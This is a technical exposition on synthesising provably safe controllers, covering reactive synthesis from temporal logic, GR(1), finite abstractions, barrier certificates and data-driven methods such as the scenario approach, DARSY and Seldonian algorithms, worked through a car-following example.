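Each step of the division example used the postcondition. The invariant came from dropping part of it, the guard from negating that part, and the body from an equation that had to remain true. No one has a postcondition from which to derive a network that detects pedestrians. Training instead makes many small adjustments that reduce the network's average error on a set of examples, and none of them requires a proof of what the network will do with a new image.

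Engineers want a network to behave well on images that nobody has labelled, but a specification made up of labelled examples doesn't cover those images. If the specification requires only the right answer on each of 50,000 labelled images, a programmer could easily refine it into a table that lists the images and their labels. The table would be correct by construction but useless on any other image.

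Refinement can still produce the program around the network. If the car has only an estimate y of the gap x, we can treat the network as a hole in the program with the postcondition that y is within 1 metre of x. With w at least −2, the next gap is safe if u ≤ x − 12. Since x is at least y − 1, the rule u = y − 13 meets this condition. The rule is limited as before to the range from −2 to 5. The lower limit does not make it unsafe, because backing off at 2 metres a second cancels the other driver's worst possible action. The rule's safety proof is complete, provided the network's error stays within 1 metre.

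Refinement rules cannot prove that a network's estimate stays within the allowed margin, because nobody can derive the network's accuracy in fog or at dusk from a formula. Engineers can instead measure how often it does and assign a probability.

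## Computing a controller from a temporal-logic specification

In the division example, a person had to find the invariant, and most of the students using CorC and KeY got stuck at that step. Reactive synthesis leaves the search to an algorithm. An engineer supplies a temporal-logic specification and a model of the plant and environment, and the algorithm either returns a controller that satisfies the specification or reports that none exists. "Reactive" refers to systems that run indefinitely and keep responding to inputs, as controllers and digital circuits do.

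### From Church's problem to a game

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of constructing a circuit that meets a given logical requirement on its inputs and outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. In 1969 Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved the problem by treating it as an infinite game, and Michael Rabin found another solution using automata that read infinite trees. Both solutions were far too slow to use because Church's requirements were written in an extremely expressive logic. Interest revived after Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic to computer science in 1977.

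A specification is realisable only if some controller satisfies it whatever the environment does. The first attempts at synthesis from temporal logic, around 1981, overlooked the environment. Pnueli recalls in *Synthesis of Designs* (2006) that Pierre Wolper and Allen Emerson both concluded that a system exists whenever its specification is satisfiable, meaning that at least one sequence of events makes it true. This condition is too weak. If the car can't fall back, so that u ranges only from 0 to 5, "always x ≥ 10" is still satisfiable, since a gap of 30 stays at 30 when u and w are always 0, but the other driver need not keep w at 0. In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed how to decide whether an LTL specification is realisable.

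This approach treats the environment as an opponent in order to cover every behaviour that the model permits. In each round both players make a move, and the controller wins if the resulting infinite sequence satisfies the specification. A strategy is a rule for choosing the controller's moves, and it is winning if it works against every sequence of opposing moves. The order of moves matters. In the games that Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011) solve in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, the environment moves first and the system responds. In the driving example, by contrast, the car has to choose u before the other driver contributes w. If the car could choose u after observing w, the condition for a safe step would relax to u ≤ x + w − 10.

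LTL specifications combine a few operators:

| Formula | Meaning | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| G p | p holds always | G (x ≥ 10) |
| F p | p holds eventually | F (x ≤ 20) |
| X p | p holds at the next step | X (x ≥ 10) |
| p U q | p holds until q does, and q does eventually hold | (u ≤ 0) U (x ≥ 30) |
| GF p | p holds infinitely often | GF (x ≤ 20) |
| FG p | from some moment on, p holds for good | FG (x ≤ 20) |

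"Always x ≥ 10" is a safety property because any violation shows up after finitely many steps. "Infinitely often x ≤ 20" is a liveness property, which can't be violated within finitely many steps because the gap x might still fall to 20 or below later.

### Discarding the losing states

For a safety property, the algorithm keeps a set W of states that might be safe and removes the ones that turn out not to be:

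```
W := all states that satisfy the requirement
repeat
    old := W
    W := the states in old with at least one action
         after which every possible next state is in old
until W = old
```

If the algorithm removes a state, the environment can force a violation from it within a known number of steps. In every remaining state, the controller has an action that keeps the system in W, so it can keep the system there forever. W is therefore an invariant that the algorithm has computed from the requirement and the model. If the model has finitely many states, the loop must end, because each round except the last removes at least one state.

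For the car, W starts as all gaps of at least 10. The safest action is u = −2 and the worst contribution is w = −2. They cancel, so the next gap is no smaller than the present one. The first round removes nothing and the algorithm stops: every gap of at least 10 is safe. The permitted actions are those with x − u − 2 ≥ 10, or

u ≤ x − 12.

At a gap of 10 the car must fall back at 2 metres a second. At 12 it may hold its speed or fall back, and from 17 upwards every action is allowed. This is the cautious rule the designer would have worked out by hand from the true range of w. The algorithm returns all the permitted actions, so a designer can choose among them for comfort or fuel economy. Shields, which filter the actions of a learned component, rely on the same computation.

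For the car that can't fall back, the safest action is u = 0, but the gap can still shrink by 2 metres each second. The first round removes gaps below 12, because from there the other driver can force a violation in one second. The second round removes gaps below 14, because from there the other driver can force the gap below 12. Each later round raises the boundary by another 2 metres. If the model covers whole-metre gaps up to 200 and counts anything larger as 200, the set is empty after 96 rounds and the algorithm reports that no controller exists. The same computation also produces the opponent's winning strategy, which is to contribute −2 every second. Starting from 200, this brings the gap to 8 after 96 seconds.

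With no upper limit on the gap, the boundary would keep rising and the loop would never end. Nilsson and colleagues list this as one disadvantage of computing directly with continuous quantities, because the algorithm is guaranteed to terminate only for finite models.

A report that no controller exists is useful because the engineer learns from it that the car needs a way to fall back, or that the model needs a stronger assumption about the vehicle ahead. Testing could only have shown that one design after another failed.

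### What full LTL costs, and what GR(1) saves

Liveness makes the game harder because the controller must track which required events have not yet happened. The standard method for full LTL translates the formula into an automaton that does this tracking, then makes the automaton deterministic, so that each input leads to exactly one next state. Each step can cause exponential growth. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential running time in the worst case. For example, 2 to the power of 2ⁿ grows from 65,536 at n = 4 to about 18 quintillion at n = 6, so a slightly longer specification can make a feasible problem infeasible. Bloem and colleagues write that this result discouraged many practitioners from trying synthesis on a system of any size.

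Much of the practical work since then has used a restricted form called Generalized Reactivity(1), or GR(1). A GR(1) specification contains starting conditions and step-by-step rules for both players, plus a liveness part of the form

(GF p₁ and … and GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ and … and GF qₙ).

In words, if the environment makes each p true infinitely often, the system must make each q true infinitely often.

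In an example from *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019), two robots share a maze of six cells, and every trip between the bottom and the top passes through the middle. The controlled robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. No controller can ensure this if the other robot may stay in the middle forever. The designer therefore assumes that the other robot visits the lower left and upper right corners infinitely often, which means it must repeatedly leave the middle.

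The GR(1) algorithm consists of three nested loops. It allows the controller to reach its current goal and turn to the next, get closer to the current goal, or wait while the environment has not yet reached one of its own goals (Ehlers and Khalimov, 2024, *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis*). The controller can wait forever only if the environment breaks the assumption made about it.

With N states, m assumptions and n guarantees, the bound on the number of symbolic steps is proportional to m·n·N². Each step finds all states with an action that leads safely into a given set. The maze has 30 arrangements of the two robots, so the formula gives 2·2·30² = 3,600. A design with 20 yes/no variables has about a million states, and each further variable doubles N and quadruples the bound. GR(1) synthesis is still exponential in the number of variables, but it avoids the second exponential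 of general LTL synthesis.

Synthesis from GR(1) specifications is faster than from full LTL, but engineers can express less in them. *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language built on GR(1), notes that the form covers most of the well-known patterns in LTL specifications. But Ehlers and Khalimov point out that the standard algorithm can't be used if even one property falls outside GR(1), such as "eventually the robot always stays in some stable zone". Switching to a tool for full LTL then causes an abrupt slowdown. Their own method accepts any LTL liveness property and slows down more gradually as a specification departs from GR(1).

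Even within GR(1), scaling remains a problem. Bloem and colleagues synthesised an arbiter for AMBA, a widely used standard for connecting the parts of a chip. The arbiter decides which device may use the shared connection. It was one of the first realistic industrial designs to be synthesised, but *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) notes that computing time and circuit size rose steeply with the number of devices.

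### Results from the synthesis competition

Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition called SYNTCOMP. It began in 2014 with five tools and only safety specifications, as Jacobs, Bloem and colleagues (2015) report in *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)*. The 2025 track for full LTL had 1,586 specifications, and each tool had an hour and 160 gigabytes of memory per specification. The winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 (82%). SemML, which uses machine learning to guide its search through the game, solved 1,295. The best tools can therefore solve most of the benchmark problems even though synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, but these problems are still mostly small compared with industrial designs.

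*Natural Synthesis* (2026) reports a higher score with a language model, GPT-5.5. For each specification, the model wrote either a circuit or, if it classed the specification as unrealisable, an environment strategy that defeats every circuit. A model checker tested each answer and returned a counterexample if the answer was wrong. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 specifications at the first attempt and 1,467 (92%) after up to two corrections. With its reasoning switched off, it solved 123.

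The comparison is not quite even, since the language model did not run under the competition's time and memory limits. The benchmarks are also public, although the researchers removed names and comments that might have given away the answers. But results on large instances support the same conclusion. On the largest versions of 57 benchmark families, the best conventional tools solved 19 and another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved about 38.

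The language model generates a candidate circuit, and the guarantee comes entirely from checking that circuit afterwards. This suits digital circuits, which are easy to model exactly. If the language model fails to find a correct circuit, the engineer still does not know whether one exists, whereas a synthesis algorithm with enough time and memory always determines this.

### Grids and barrier certificates for continuous plants

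A circuit has finitely many states, but a car's speed and position vary continuously. The usual solution is a finite abstraction, in which the engineer divides the range of each quantity into cells and computes, for each cell and action, every cell the plant could reach by the next time step. The algorithm then solves the game on the cells, and the resulting controller looks up the cell that contains the current state.

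A coarse grid makes the controller more cautious. Suppose we divide the car's gaps into cells 4 metres wide (8 to 12, 12 to 16 and so on). The first cell contains some unsafe gaps, so the algorithm discards all of it, including the safe gaps between 10 and 12. In the second cell, the true gap could be as small as 12, and the gap after the action must also be at least 12, so the only permitted action is u = −2. This restriction applies even at a gap of 15, where the exact rule would have allowed u = 3.

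As with abstraction in model checking, a controller that works on the cells also works on the real plant if the model is right, but failure to find one may only mean that the grid is too coarse. Refining the grid takes a lot of computation, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities. At 100 cells per quantity, three quantities need a million cells and six need a trillion.

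Barrier certificates avoid the grid. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, describe a barrier certificate as a function B that assigns a number to every state and has a level η that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. For a plant with a controller, the conditions are:

- B(x) ≤ η for every starting state x.
- B(x) > η for every unsafe state x.
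- In every state x, some action ensures that B(next state) ≤ B(x), whatever the environment does.

The system starts at or below η and B never rises, so the system can't reach an unsafe state.

For the car, B(x) = 10 − x with η = 0 meets the first two conditions if the car starts at a gap of at least 10. The third requires that the gap never shrink, so the car has to fall back at 2 metres a second forever, which is safe but prevents it from following another car. The function B(x) = max(0, 10 − x) works better because it is 0 at every safe gap, so at those gaps the third condition requires only that the next gap be at least 10. This gives the same bound as before, u ≤ x − 12, without using cells.

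Engineers often choose a form for B, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and a solver looks for coefficients that meet the conditions. If it finds none, they can conclude nothing about safety, because a certificate of another form may exist. One relaxation makes a certificate easier to find by letting B rise slightly for a few steps, as long as it ends each block of k steps no higher than it started.

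Both approaches require a model of the plant, because the third condition and every arrow between cells depend on the plant's next state. Researchers have also developed abstractions and certificates that use recorded data instead of a model.

### The cruise controller

The cruise-control study by Nilsson and colleagues applied both a finite abstraction and a method that works directly with continuous sets. The specification has two modes. With the researchers' settings, the system must eventually hold the driver's chosen speed of 25 metres a second when the gap is at least 35 metres. At smaller gaps, the time headway, which is the gap divided by the car's speed, must never fall below 1 second and must eventually settle at 1.4 seconds. If other traffic makes the system switch between the modes forever, neither the speed target nor the 1.4-second target applies, as in the international standard.

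Writing this in LTL exposed an ambiguity in the standard. To "maintain" a speed could mean not exceeding it or staying close to it. The researchers computed controllers for both readings, and neither reading was less restrictive in every situation.

| | Finite abstraction | Continuous sets |
|---|---|---|
| How it represents the plant | Grid with a spacing of 0.5 for the car's speed, the gap and the other vehicle's speed | Regions with flat sides, described by linear inequalities |
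| Treatment of air resistance | Used directly | Replaced by a linear formula, with a margin for the error |
| Computing time on the same desktop computer | 70 hours for the abstraction, then about 18 for the controller | 1 minute 50 seconds |

The grid has about 1.2 million points, which for only three quantities already took days of computing.

In the main test, a vehicle cut in 30 metres ahead of the simulated car and began to slow. Both controllers met every constraint throughout, in a simple simulation and in the detailed industrial one. The controllers also ran 100 times a second on a radio-controlled car, so they are fast enough for real hardware.

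The main results assume that the vehicle ahead never exceeds 20 metres a second and never brakes harder than 0.97 metres per second squared, about a tenth of the acceleration of gravity. These limits exclude a firm but ordinary stop, although Nilsson and colleagues consider their assumptions about the lead vehicle not particularly restrictive. When they allowed speeds of up to 35 metres a second and braking of up to 3 metres per second squared, the controller could guarantee safety from noticeably fewer combinations of speed and gap. The proof also leaves out sensor noise and measurement delays.

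In this study and in reactive synthesis generally, a model of the controller is no longer needed, but a model of the plant and environment still is. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, define the problem as having two inputs, that model and the specification. Synthesis depends on the model more than Dijkstra's derivations did, because an algorithm uses only what the model contains, whereas a person deriving a controller by hand might notice that real drivers sometimes brake harder than the model assumes.

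### When the environment assumption fails

GR(1) synthesis usually aims for strict realisability. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) states that, for safety, the system must follow its step-by-step rules for as long as the environment has followed its own up to that moment. The guarantee lapses after the environment's first violation.

For example, suppose the gap is 10, the car falls back at 2 metres a second, and the vehicle ahead brakes so hard that w = −3. The gap is now 9. The algorithm discarded this state at the start, so the controller contains no action for it. Falling back further would be sensible, and with w = 0 the gap would return to 11 a second later, but a designer has to add that behaviour separately. An advantage of synthesis is that it makes the safe set explicit. Nilsson and colleagues suggest using the set's boundary to decide when the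 cruise controller should hand over to emergency braking or the driver. Seshia and colleagues add that assumptions that a system can monitor while running may be easier to identify during synthesis than afterwards, although so far they have shown this only in simple cases.

An assumption can also fail because of the controller. A GR(1) specification is an implication, which is true whenever its first half, the assumption about the environment, is false. A controller can therefore satisfy the specification by preventing the environment from satisfying the assumption. Majumdar and colleagues got such a controller when they gave the maze problem to slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool. Once the other robot has moved up through the middle, the controlled robot goes to the lower left corner and stays there forever. The other robot can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption is false and the controlled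 robot no longer has to visit its own corners. The controller is formally correct but doesn't do what the designer wanted. Majumdar and colleagues note that synthesis tools regularly produce such results.

Majumdar and colleagues add the requirement that, at every moment, the environment must still have some way to fulfil its liveness assumptions. A designer can't add this as another LTL formula, because LTL describes single sequences of events and the requirement concerns which other sequences remain possible. They therefore changed the algorithm, which now has four nested loops instead of three but the same order of worst-case complexity. In the maze it produces the intended behaviour, with each robot waiting for the other to pass. However, if the other robot breaks down in the middle, the controlled robot will wait forever, which still satisfies the specification.

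## Replacing the model with data

Reactive synthesis could give the car a safe rule because someone had already written down how the gap changes and how far w can range. For many plants, nobody can do this. Samari and colleagues note that the available models are often either too simplified to be complete or too complex to be useful. Recorded behaviour is easier to obtain. An engineer can start a car at a gap x, apply a closing speed u and record the gap x⁺ one second later, without knowing any equations. Data-driven synthesis builds a controller or a certificate from many such triples (x, u, x⁺). In place of the model, it needs an assumption about the cases nobody recorded.

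### Indirect and direct methods

An indirect method fits a model to the data and then applies ordinary synthesis to it. The designer has to allow for the difference between the fitted model and the real plant. *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) estimates from samples how likely each next state is and bounds the error of the estimate. It then builds a finite abstraction whose transition probabilities are ranges wide enough to cover that error. The bound assumes that the true probabilities belong to the family of functions that the method can fit. A finite dataset can reveal a bad fit at the sampled points, but it cannot prove that this assumption holds. Samari and colleagues consider the mismatch between model and plant hard to quantify in general, so indirect methods mainly suit linear plants and certain classes of nonlinear ones.

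A direct method computes the controller or certificate from data without fitting equations. The term "model-free" is slightly inaccurate, since many direct methods produce a finite abstraction, which is itself a model because it lists which states can follow which. But the designer doesn't have to choose a form for the equations or bound the error of the fit.

### The scenario approach

Many design problems amount to choosing a few numbers, such as the coefficients of a barrier certificate or the safety margin in the car's rule, so that a condition holds in every case. Nobody can check the condition directly, because there are infinitely many cases and it involves the unknown plant. The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore, Marco Campi and others developed in the 2000s, imposes the condition only on N random samples and chooses the best numbers that satisfy it there. A theorem then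 bounds the probability that a new sample violates the condition.

The standard theorem applies to convex problems, in which any mixture of two acceptable choices is also acceptable. If the designer fits d numbers, N must be large enough that

Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summing over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i samples out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing fewer than d failures in N independent trials when each trial fails with probability ε.

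Suppose the car's designer does not know m, the most the other driver can shrink the gap in one second. A safe rule is then u ≤ x − 10 − m. The smallest m that covers every recorded second is the largest shrinkage in the data, so the designer uses that value. With one fitted number, the formula reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the smallest N that satisfies this is 688.

If the largest shrinkage in 688 observations is 1.7 metres, the rule becomes u ≤ x − 11.7. With 99.9% confidence, the chance of a larger shrinkage in a new second is at most 1%. The true limit is 2 metres, which cannot be determined from the data, so the rule can still fail.

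Each additional fitted number requires more data. With the same ε and β, fitting two numbers requires 920 observations and fitting ten requires about 2,260. As in the test of a fixed rule, lowering β increases the required number of observations far less than lowering ε.

The theorem holds for any probability distribution, but it assumes that the samples are independent and that new cases come from the same distribution. A driver who is braking now will probably still be braking a second later, so 688 consecutive seconds of one drive are not 688 independent observations. Lavaei and Frazzoli (2022), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Symbolic Abstractions with Guaranteed Confidence*, therefore allow only one pair of consecutive states from each run of the system, so the designer needs 688 separate drives.

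Developers can partly check these assumptions against data. A correlation between successive observations would show that they are not independent, and a comparison of summer and winter drives might show that the distribution had shifted. But no test of past drives can establish that future ones will resemble them. The new controller may also change how other drivers behave. If the car starts following more closely, the driver ahead may brake more often than in the recordings.

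### From one step to a whole drive

A guarantee of 1% per second is weak for a car that drives for minutes. If the seconds are independent, the chance of at least one larger shrinkage in 100 seconds is about 63%. To keep the total risk over those 100 seconds to 1%, the designer needs an ε of about 0.0001 per second. With β still at 0.001, that requires about 69,000 observations, each from a separate drive.

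If the designer can record whole drives, an easier method is to take the largest shrinkage in each 100-second drive and treat the drive as a single observation. Then 688 drives are enough for a risk of 1% per drive, and the seconds within a drive need not be independent. The guarantee covers only drives of that length. In *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration*, Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2024) likewise limit guarantees for unknown plants in general to the time horizon of the recorded runs. They also give conditions under which a designer who knows more about the plant can extend the guarantee, for example that the plant always brings nearby states closer together.

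Another difficulty arises when an engineer picks the sampled starting states at random. Suppose a certificate or an abstraction is right everywhere except at gaps between 10 and 12 metres. If the engineer sampled gaps uniformly between 10 and 210 metres, this region is 1% of the range, so the result satisfies a PAC guarantee with ε = 0.01. But a car that follows closely may spend most of its time in that region. Coppola and colleagues criticise an earlier data-driven abstraction on these grounds, because it chained together one-step transitions that its developers had sampled uniformly, although the states no longer follow a uniform distribution after the first step.

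A barrier certificate is a function whose value must never rise as the system runs. To find one from data, the designer chooses a form for the function, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and uses the recorded next state x⁺ wherever the next state appears in the conditions. A solver then picks coefficients that satisfy the conditions at every sample. If the guarantee allows the value to rise in 1% of states, it no longer proves that the system can never reach an unsafe state, because one visit to one of those states may be enough to take the system across the boundary that separates it from the unsafe states.

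### A controller from sampled runs

Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, remove the exceptional region by adding an assumption about the plant. One of their test cases is a boost converter, a circuit that raises a voltage by switching between two modes. The controller has to bring the current and the voltage into a target range and keep them there. The method works as follows:

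1. Divide the range of currents and voltages into cells, here 200 by 200. With two modes, this gives 80,000 pairs of a cell and an action.
2. For each pair, run the plant for one sampling period from N random points in the cell, and once from the cell's centre.
3. For each pair, fit a growth bound, which limits how far apart two runs can end given how far apart they began. It has the form: distance at the end ≤ θ₁ · (distance at the start) + θ₂. The solver finds the smallest θ₁ and θ₂ that satisfy this at every sample with a margin γ to spare.
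4. Draw a box around the point where the run from the centre ended, with its size given by the growth bound and the margin. Every cell that the box touches counts as a possible successor. Together these transitions form the finite abstraction.
5. Solve the resulting game between controller and environment, as in model-based synthesis, and store the chosen action for each cell.

The margin γ accounts for the points between the samples. Its size depends on the Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the end point can change as the starting point changes. Here Kazemi and colleagues estimated the constant at 0.9935, which makes γ about 0.002, or two fifths of a cell's width. In this method ε does not appear in the final guarantee, but a smaller ε means more samples and a smaller margin, so the controller can be less conservative.

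With ε = 0.01 and an overall β of 0.01, they used 1,807 runs for each pair, or about 145 million in total. Simulating the runs and building the abstraction took 22 minutes. The resulting controller could achieve the goal from 37,783 of the 40,000 cells. When they added a small random disturbance to the current, each pair needed 2,285 runs, and the controller could achieve the goal from slightly fewer cells (37,414).

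The reported number of runs, 1,807, seems low for the stated method. In two dimensions the growth bound has six coefficients, and the permitted 1% has to be shared among 80,000 pairs, so the scenario formula gives about 2,780 runs per pair. The reported number corresponds to two coefficients and 40,000 cells. The difference hardly affects whether the approach is practical in a simulator, but the stated confidence depends on which form of the growth bound the program used.

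### Valid everywhere, or nearly everywhere

Kazemi and colleagues state their guarantee as "valid on the entire state space" with confidence 1 − β. If one repeated the whole procedure 100 times with fresh samples and β = 0.01, on average at least 99 of the resulting abstractions would include every transition the real plant can make. Under a PAC guarantee with the same β and ε = 0.01, on average at least 99 would meet the guarantee too, but each of those could be wrong on up to 1% of its cases.

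Even a small region of error matters because synthesis searches for any strategy that wins on the abstraction. If the samples missed a dangerous outcome in some cell, a route through that cell looks safe, and the algorithm may well choose it.

This happened when Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with a PAC method on a model of a small power grid. The PAC method classified 1,079 cells as winning that a model-based calculation did not. In one of them, the largest disturbance pushed the system out of the supposed winning region in a single step. The winning region from Kazemi and colleagues' method lay entirely inside the model-based one and covered about 91% of it, so the extra safety made the controller somewhat more cautious.

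However, the 99% confidence (1 − β) assumes a valid Lipschitz constant, and Kazemi and colleagues only estimated theirs. They ran the plant from pairs of nearby points, divided the distance between the end points by the distance between the starting points, and recorded the largest ratio in each batch. They then fitted an extreme value distribution to these ratios and used its upper limit as the estimate. They acknowledge that this estimate converges to the true constant only as the number of samples goes to infinity. β does not include the probability that the estimate is too low.

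Two runs that separate faster than a proposed Lipschitz constant allows are enough to disprove it. No finite set of tests can confirm the constant, because the system may behave differently between the tested points. For example, a road may have a short patch of ice between two places where the engineers tested the brakes.

### Lipschitz constants and known structure

Samari and colleagues group data-driven guarantees into three families. The method of Kazemi and colleagues belongs in the middle column.

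| | Scenario approach | Lipschitz continuity | Known structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Independent samples, each from a separate run | Samples that cover the whole state space; the number grows exponentially with the number of quantities | Often a single recorded run |
| Assumption in place of the model | New cases come from the same distribution as the samples | A valid Lipschitz constant | The plant belongs to a known class, such as linear or monotone plants |
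| Guarantee for a plant without random behaviour | Violation probability at most ε, with confidence 1 − β | No violations; confidence 1 − β applies only if the samples are random | No violations, if the data are rich enough and any noise has known bounds |

When samples lie on a regular grid, a Lipschitz constant can give a deterministic guarantee. Suppose the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed, so that under a fixed rule the next gap depends only on the present one. Engineers divide the gaps from 10 to 210 metres into 400 half-metre cells and test the centre of each. In every test the next gap is at least 10.5 metres. If the Lipschitz constant is 2, the next gap changes by at most 2 metres for each metre of change in the present gap. Every untested gap in this range lies within 0.25 metres of a tested one, so its next gap is at most 0.5 metres smaller than the tested one's, and therefore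 at least 10 metres.

Two quantities at the same resolution would need 160,000 tests, and three would need 64 million. The number of random samples needed also grows exponentially with the number of quantities. In the method of Lavaei and Frazzoli, the ε in the scenario formula becomes a ratio raised to the power of the number of quantities. If this ratio is 0.1, β is 0.001 and there is one number to fit, the method needs 66 samples for one quantity, 6,905 for three and about 6.9 million for six.

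Barrier certificates can allow for the margin between samples if safety matters only for a limited time. The certificate's value may then rise by a small amount c at each of T steps, as long as the total rise, cT, is less than the difference between the starting level and the unsafe level. For example, a car that starts with a gap of at least 30 metres and must keep it above 10 metres for 100 seconds can let the gap shrink by just under 0.2 metres a second.

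Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions*, drop the requirement of independent samples, so ordinary recordings of a vehicle in use can serve as data. They assume an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant and a known range for the noise. Suppose the noise w lies between −2 and 2 metres, and a gap of 20 metres with u = 0 is followed by a gap of 21. Without noise, the next gap would have been between 19 and 23 metres. If a second observation from the same gap and input gives 18.5, the noiseless value must also lie between 16.5 and 20.5, which narrows the range to between 19 and 20.5. If the Lipschitz constant is at most 1, the range at a nearby gap of 22 metres is 2 metres wider on each side.

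New data can only narrow these ranges, so the set of states from which the controller can win never shrinks as recordings are added. The same calculation can reveal a wrong assumption. If a third observation from 20 gives 23.5, the noiseless value would have to be at least 21.5, which contradicts the earlier range, so the noise must sometimes exceed 2 metres. Choosing both bounds conservatively keeps the result sound, but if they are far too loose, the method may find no controller.

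Knowing the plant's structure can reduce the amount of data needed much further. Suppose a vehicle's next speed depends linearly on its present speed v and a motor setting u, with unknown coefficients and no noise. In one recorded run, the vehicle slows from 10 to 9 with u = 0 and then moves from 9 to 9.1 with u = 2. These two steps are enough to design a controller. Multiplying the first step by 0.28 and the second by −0.2 and adding them gives a step with present speed 0.28·10 − 0.2·9 = 1, setting −0.4 and next speed 0.7. By linearity, the rule u = −0.4v reduces any speed by 30% at every step.

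The run must be varied enough for this to work. If u had been 0 in both steps, the data would have contained no information about the motor. Engineers can check this condition from the recorded numbers alone. For n quantities and m inputs, the data matrix must have rank n + m. They cannot check linearity as conclusively, although a third step that did not fit would refute it. In this simple case, the two steps also determine the unknown coefficients, 0.9 and 0.5, so the data are equivalent to a model.

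Monotonicity is a weaker kind of structure. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues, 2026) defines a plant as monotone if larger states, inputs and disturbances always lead to a next state that is at least as large. The car fits this definition if the input is the speed at which it falls back. If the car starts with a gap of 12 metres, holds its speed and meets w = −2, and the next gap is 10 metres, then the next gap will be at least 10 metres whenever the starting gap, the speed of falling back and w are all at least as large. One observation at the worst case can therefore bound the next gap across a whole region without a Lipschitz constant.

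Saoud and colleagues use monotonicity to build two abstractions. A controller for the first also works on the real plant, and if no controller exists for the second, none exists for the plant. Failing to find a controller can therefore prove that none exists, which it can't with an ordinary finite abstraction. The method applies only to ordered requirements, such as "always x ≥ 10", which stays true if x increases. As with a Lipschitz constant, a single pair of observations can disprove monotonicity, in this case by being in the wrong order, but proving it requires knowledge of the physics.

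### DARSY and its benchmarks

Until recently, engineers had to program such methods from scratch. In *DARSY*, Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first general-purpose tool for plants with unknown, partly random behaviour. The tool needs a Lipschitz bound and a simulator that can restart from any chosen state.

DARSY divides the state space into cells and samples many transitions for each pair of a cell and an action. It enlarges each observed end point into a region that accounts for the other starting points in the cell, using the Lipschitz bound to set the region's size. It then counts how many of these regions lie wholly inside a given target cell and how many merely touch it. From the two counts it calculates a range for the probability of reaching that cell. It then computes the controller that performs best when every probability takes its least favourable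 value within its range. DARSY outputs this controller and a number λ such that, with confidence 1 − β, the controller succeeds with probability at least λ.

Badings and colleagues ran DARSY on 13 benchmarks with one to four quantities, at 99.9% confidence. The table gives λ for some of them under the tool's more precise setting, which also bounds the probability of reaching whole blocks of cells.

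| Benchmark | Quantities | λ with 1,000 samples per pair | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, reach a target | 1 | 0.000 | 0.251 | 0.738 |
| Pendulum with Gaussian noise | 2 | 0.000 | 0.146 | 0.743 |
| Car climbing a hill | 2 | 0.059 | 0.772 | 0.974 |
| Steered vehicle, reach a target | 3 | 0.367 | 0.918 | 0.991 |
| Temperature, stay in a safe range | 4 | 0.633 | 0.959 | 0.995 |

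Without the bounds on blocks, λ for the one-dimensional temperature problem stayed at 0.000 even with 100,000 samples, which is a true lower bound but is of no use to an engineer.

These amounts of data are realistic only in a simulator. The hill-climbing benchmark has about 250,000 cells and three actions, so 100,000 samples per cell-action pair come to 75 billion transitions. At one transition per second, a real car would need about 2,400 years to produce them. The guarantee therefore applies to the simulator, and someone still has to show that the real plant behaves the same way.

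A controller with a low λ can still perform well. With 1,000 samples per pair, the hill-climbing controller had a λ of only 0.059, yet it succeeded in all 1,000 simulated runs from one starting state. By the formula for a fixed rule with no observed failures, those runs show with 99.9% confidence that the controller succeeds from that state with probability at least 0.993. This guarantee is much stronger than the one λ gives, and it needs no Lipschitz constant. DARSY's advantage is that it finds the controller and bounds its success from every starting cell at once. An engineer who cares about only one starting state would do better to test the controller after DARSY has found it.

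### Seldonian algorithms

Seldonian algorithms make this kind of test part of the learning procedure. Philip Thomas and colleagues presented the framework in 2019 and named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines undesirable behaviour, sets a limit on it and chooses a confidence level, 1 − β. The algorithm must have a probability of at most β, over the random choice of data, of returning a solution that breaks the limit. To make this possible, it may return "no solution found".

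A typical Seldonian algorithm splits the data into two parts. It uses one part to choose a candidate by any learning method, including a neural network, and the other for a safety test, which computes an upper confidence bound on the undesirable behaviour. If the bound is within the user's limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. The learning method needs no guarantee of its own, because a bad candidate will very probably fail the test.

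For the car, suppose the limit is a failure on 1% of drives and β is 0.001. The simplest test accepts a candidate rule if it causes no failure on 688 held-out drives. This test rejects many good rules. A rule that fails on one drive in 1,000, a tenth of the limit, has about a 50% chance of being rejected. "No solution found" therefore means only that the evidence was insufficient, whereas a synthesis algorithm can report that no controller exists.

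Designers can also spoil the test by using it repeatedly. If they try 100 unacceptable rules on the same drives and keep whichever passes, the chance that a bad one gets through can rise from 0.1% to as much as 10%. The recorded drives also took place under some other rule, so the designers must work out what would have happened under the candidate. They can replay the recorded values of w if the other driver would have behaved the same way. Otherwise they need a simulator, or a statistical method that gives more weight to recorded drives in which the actions resembled the candidate's.

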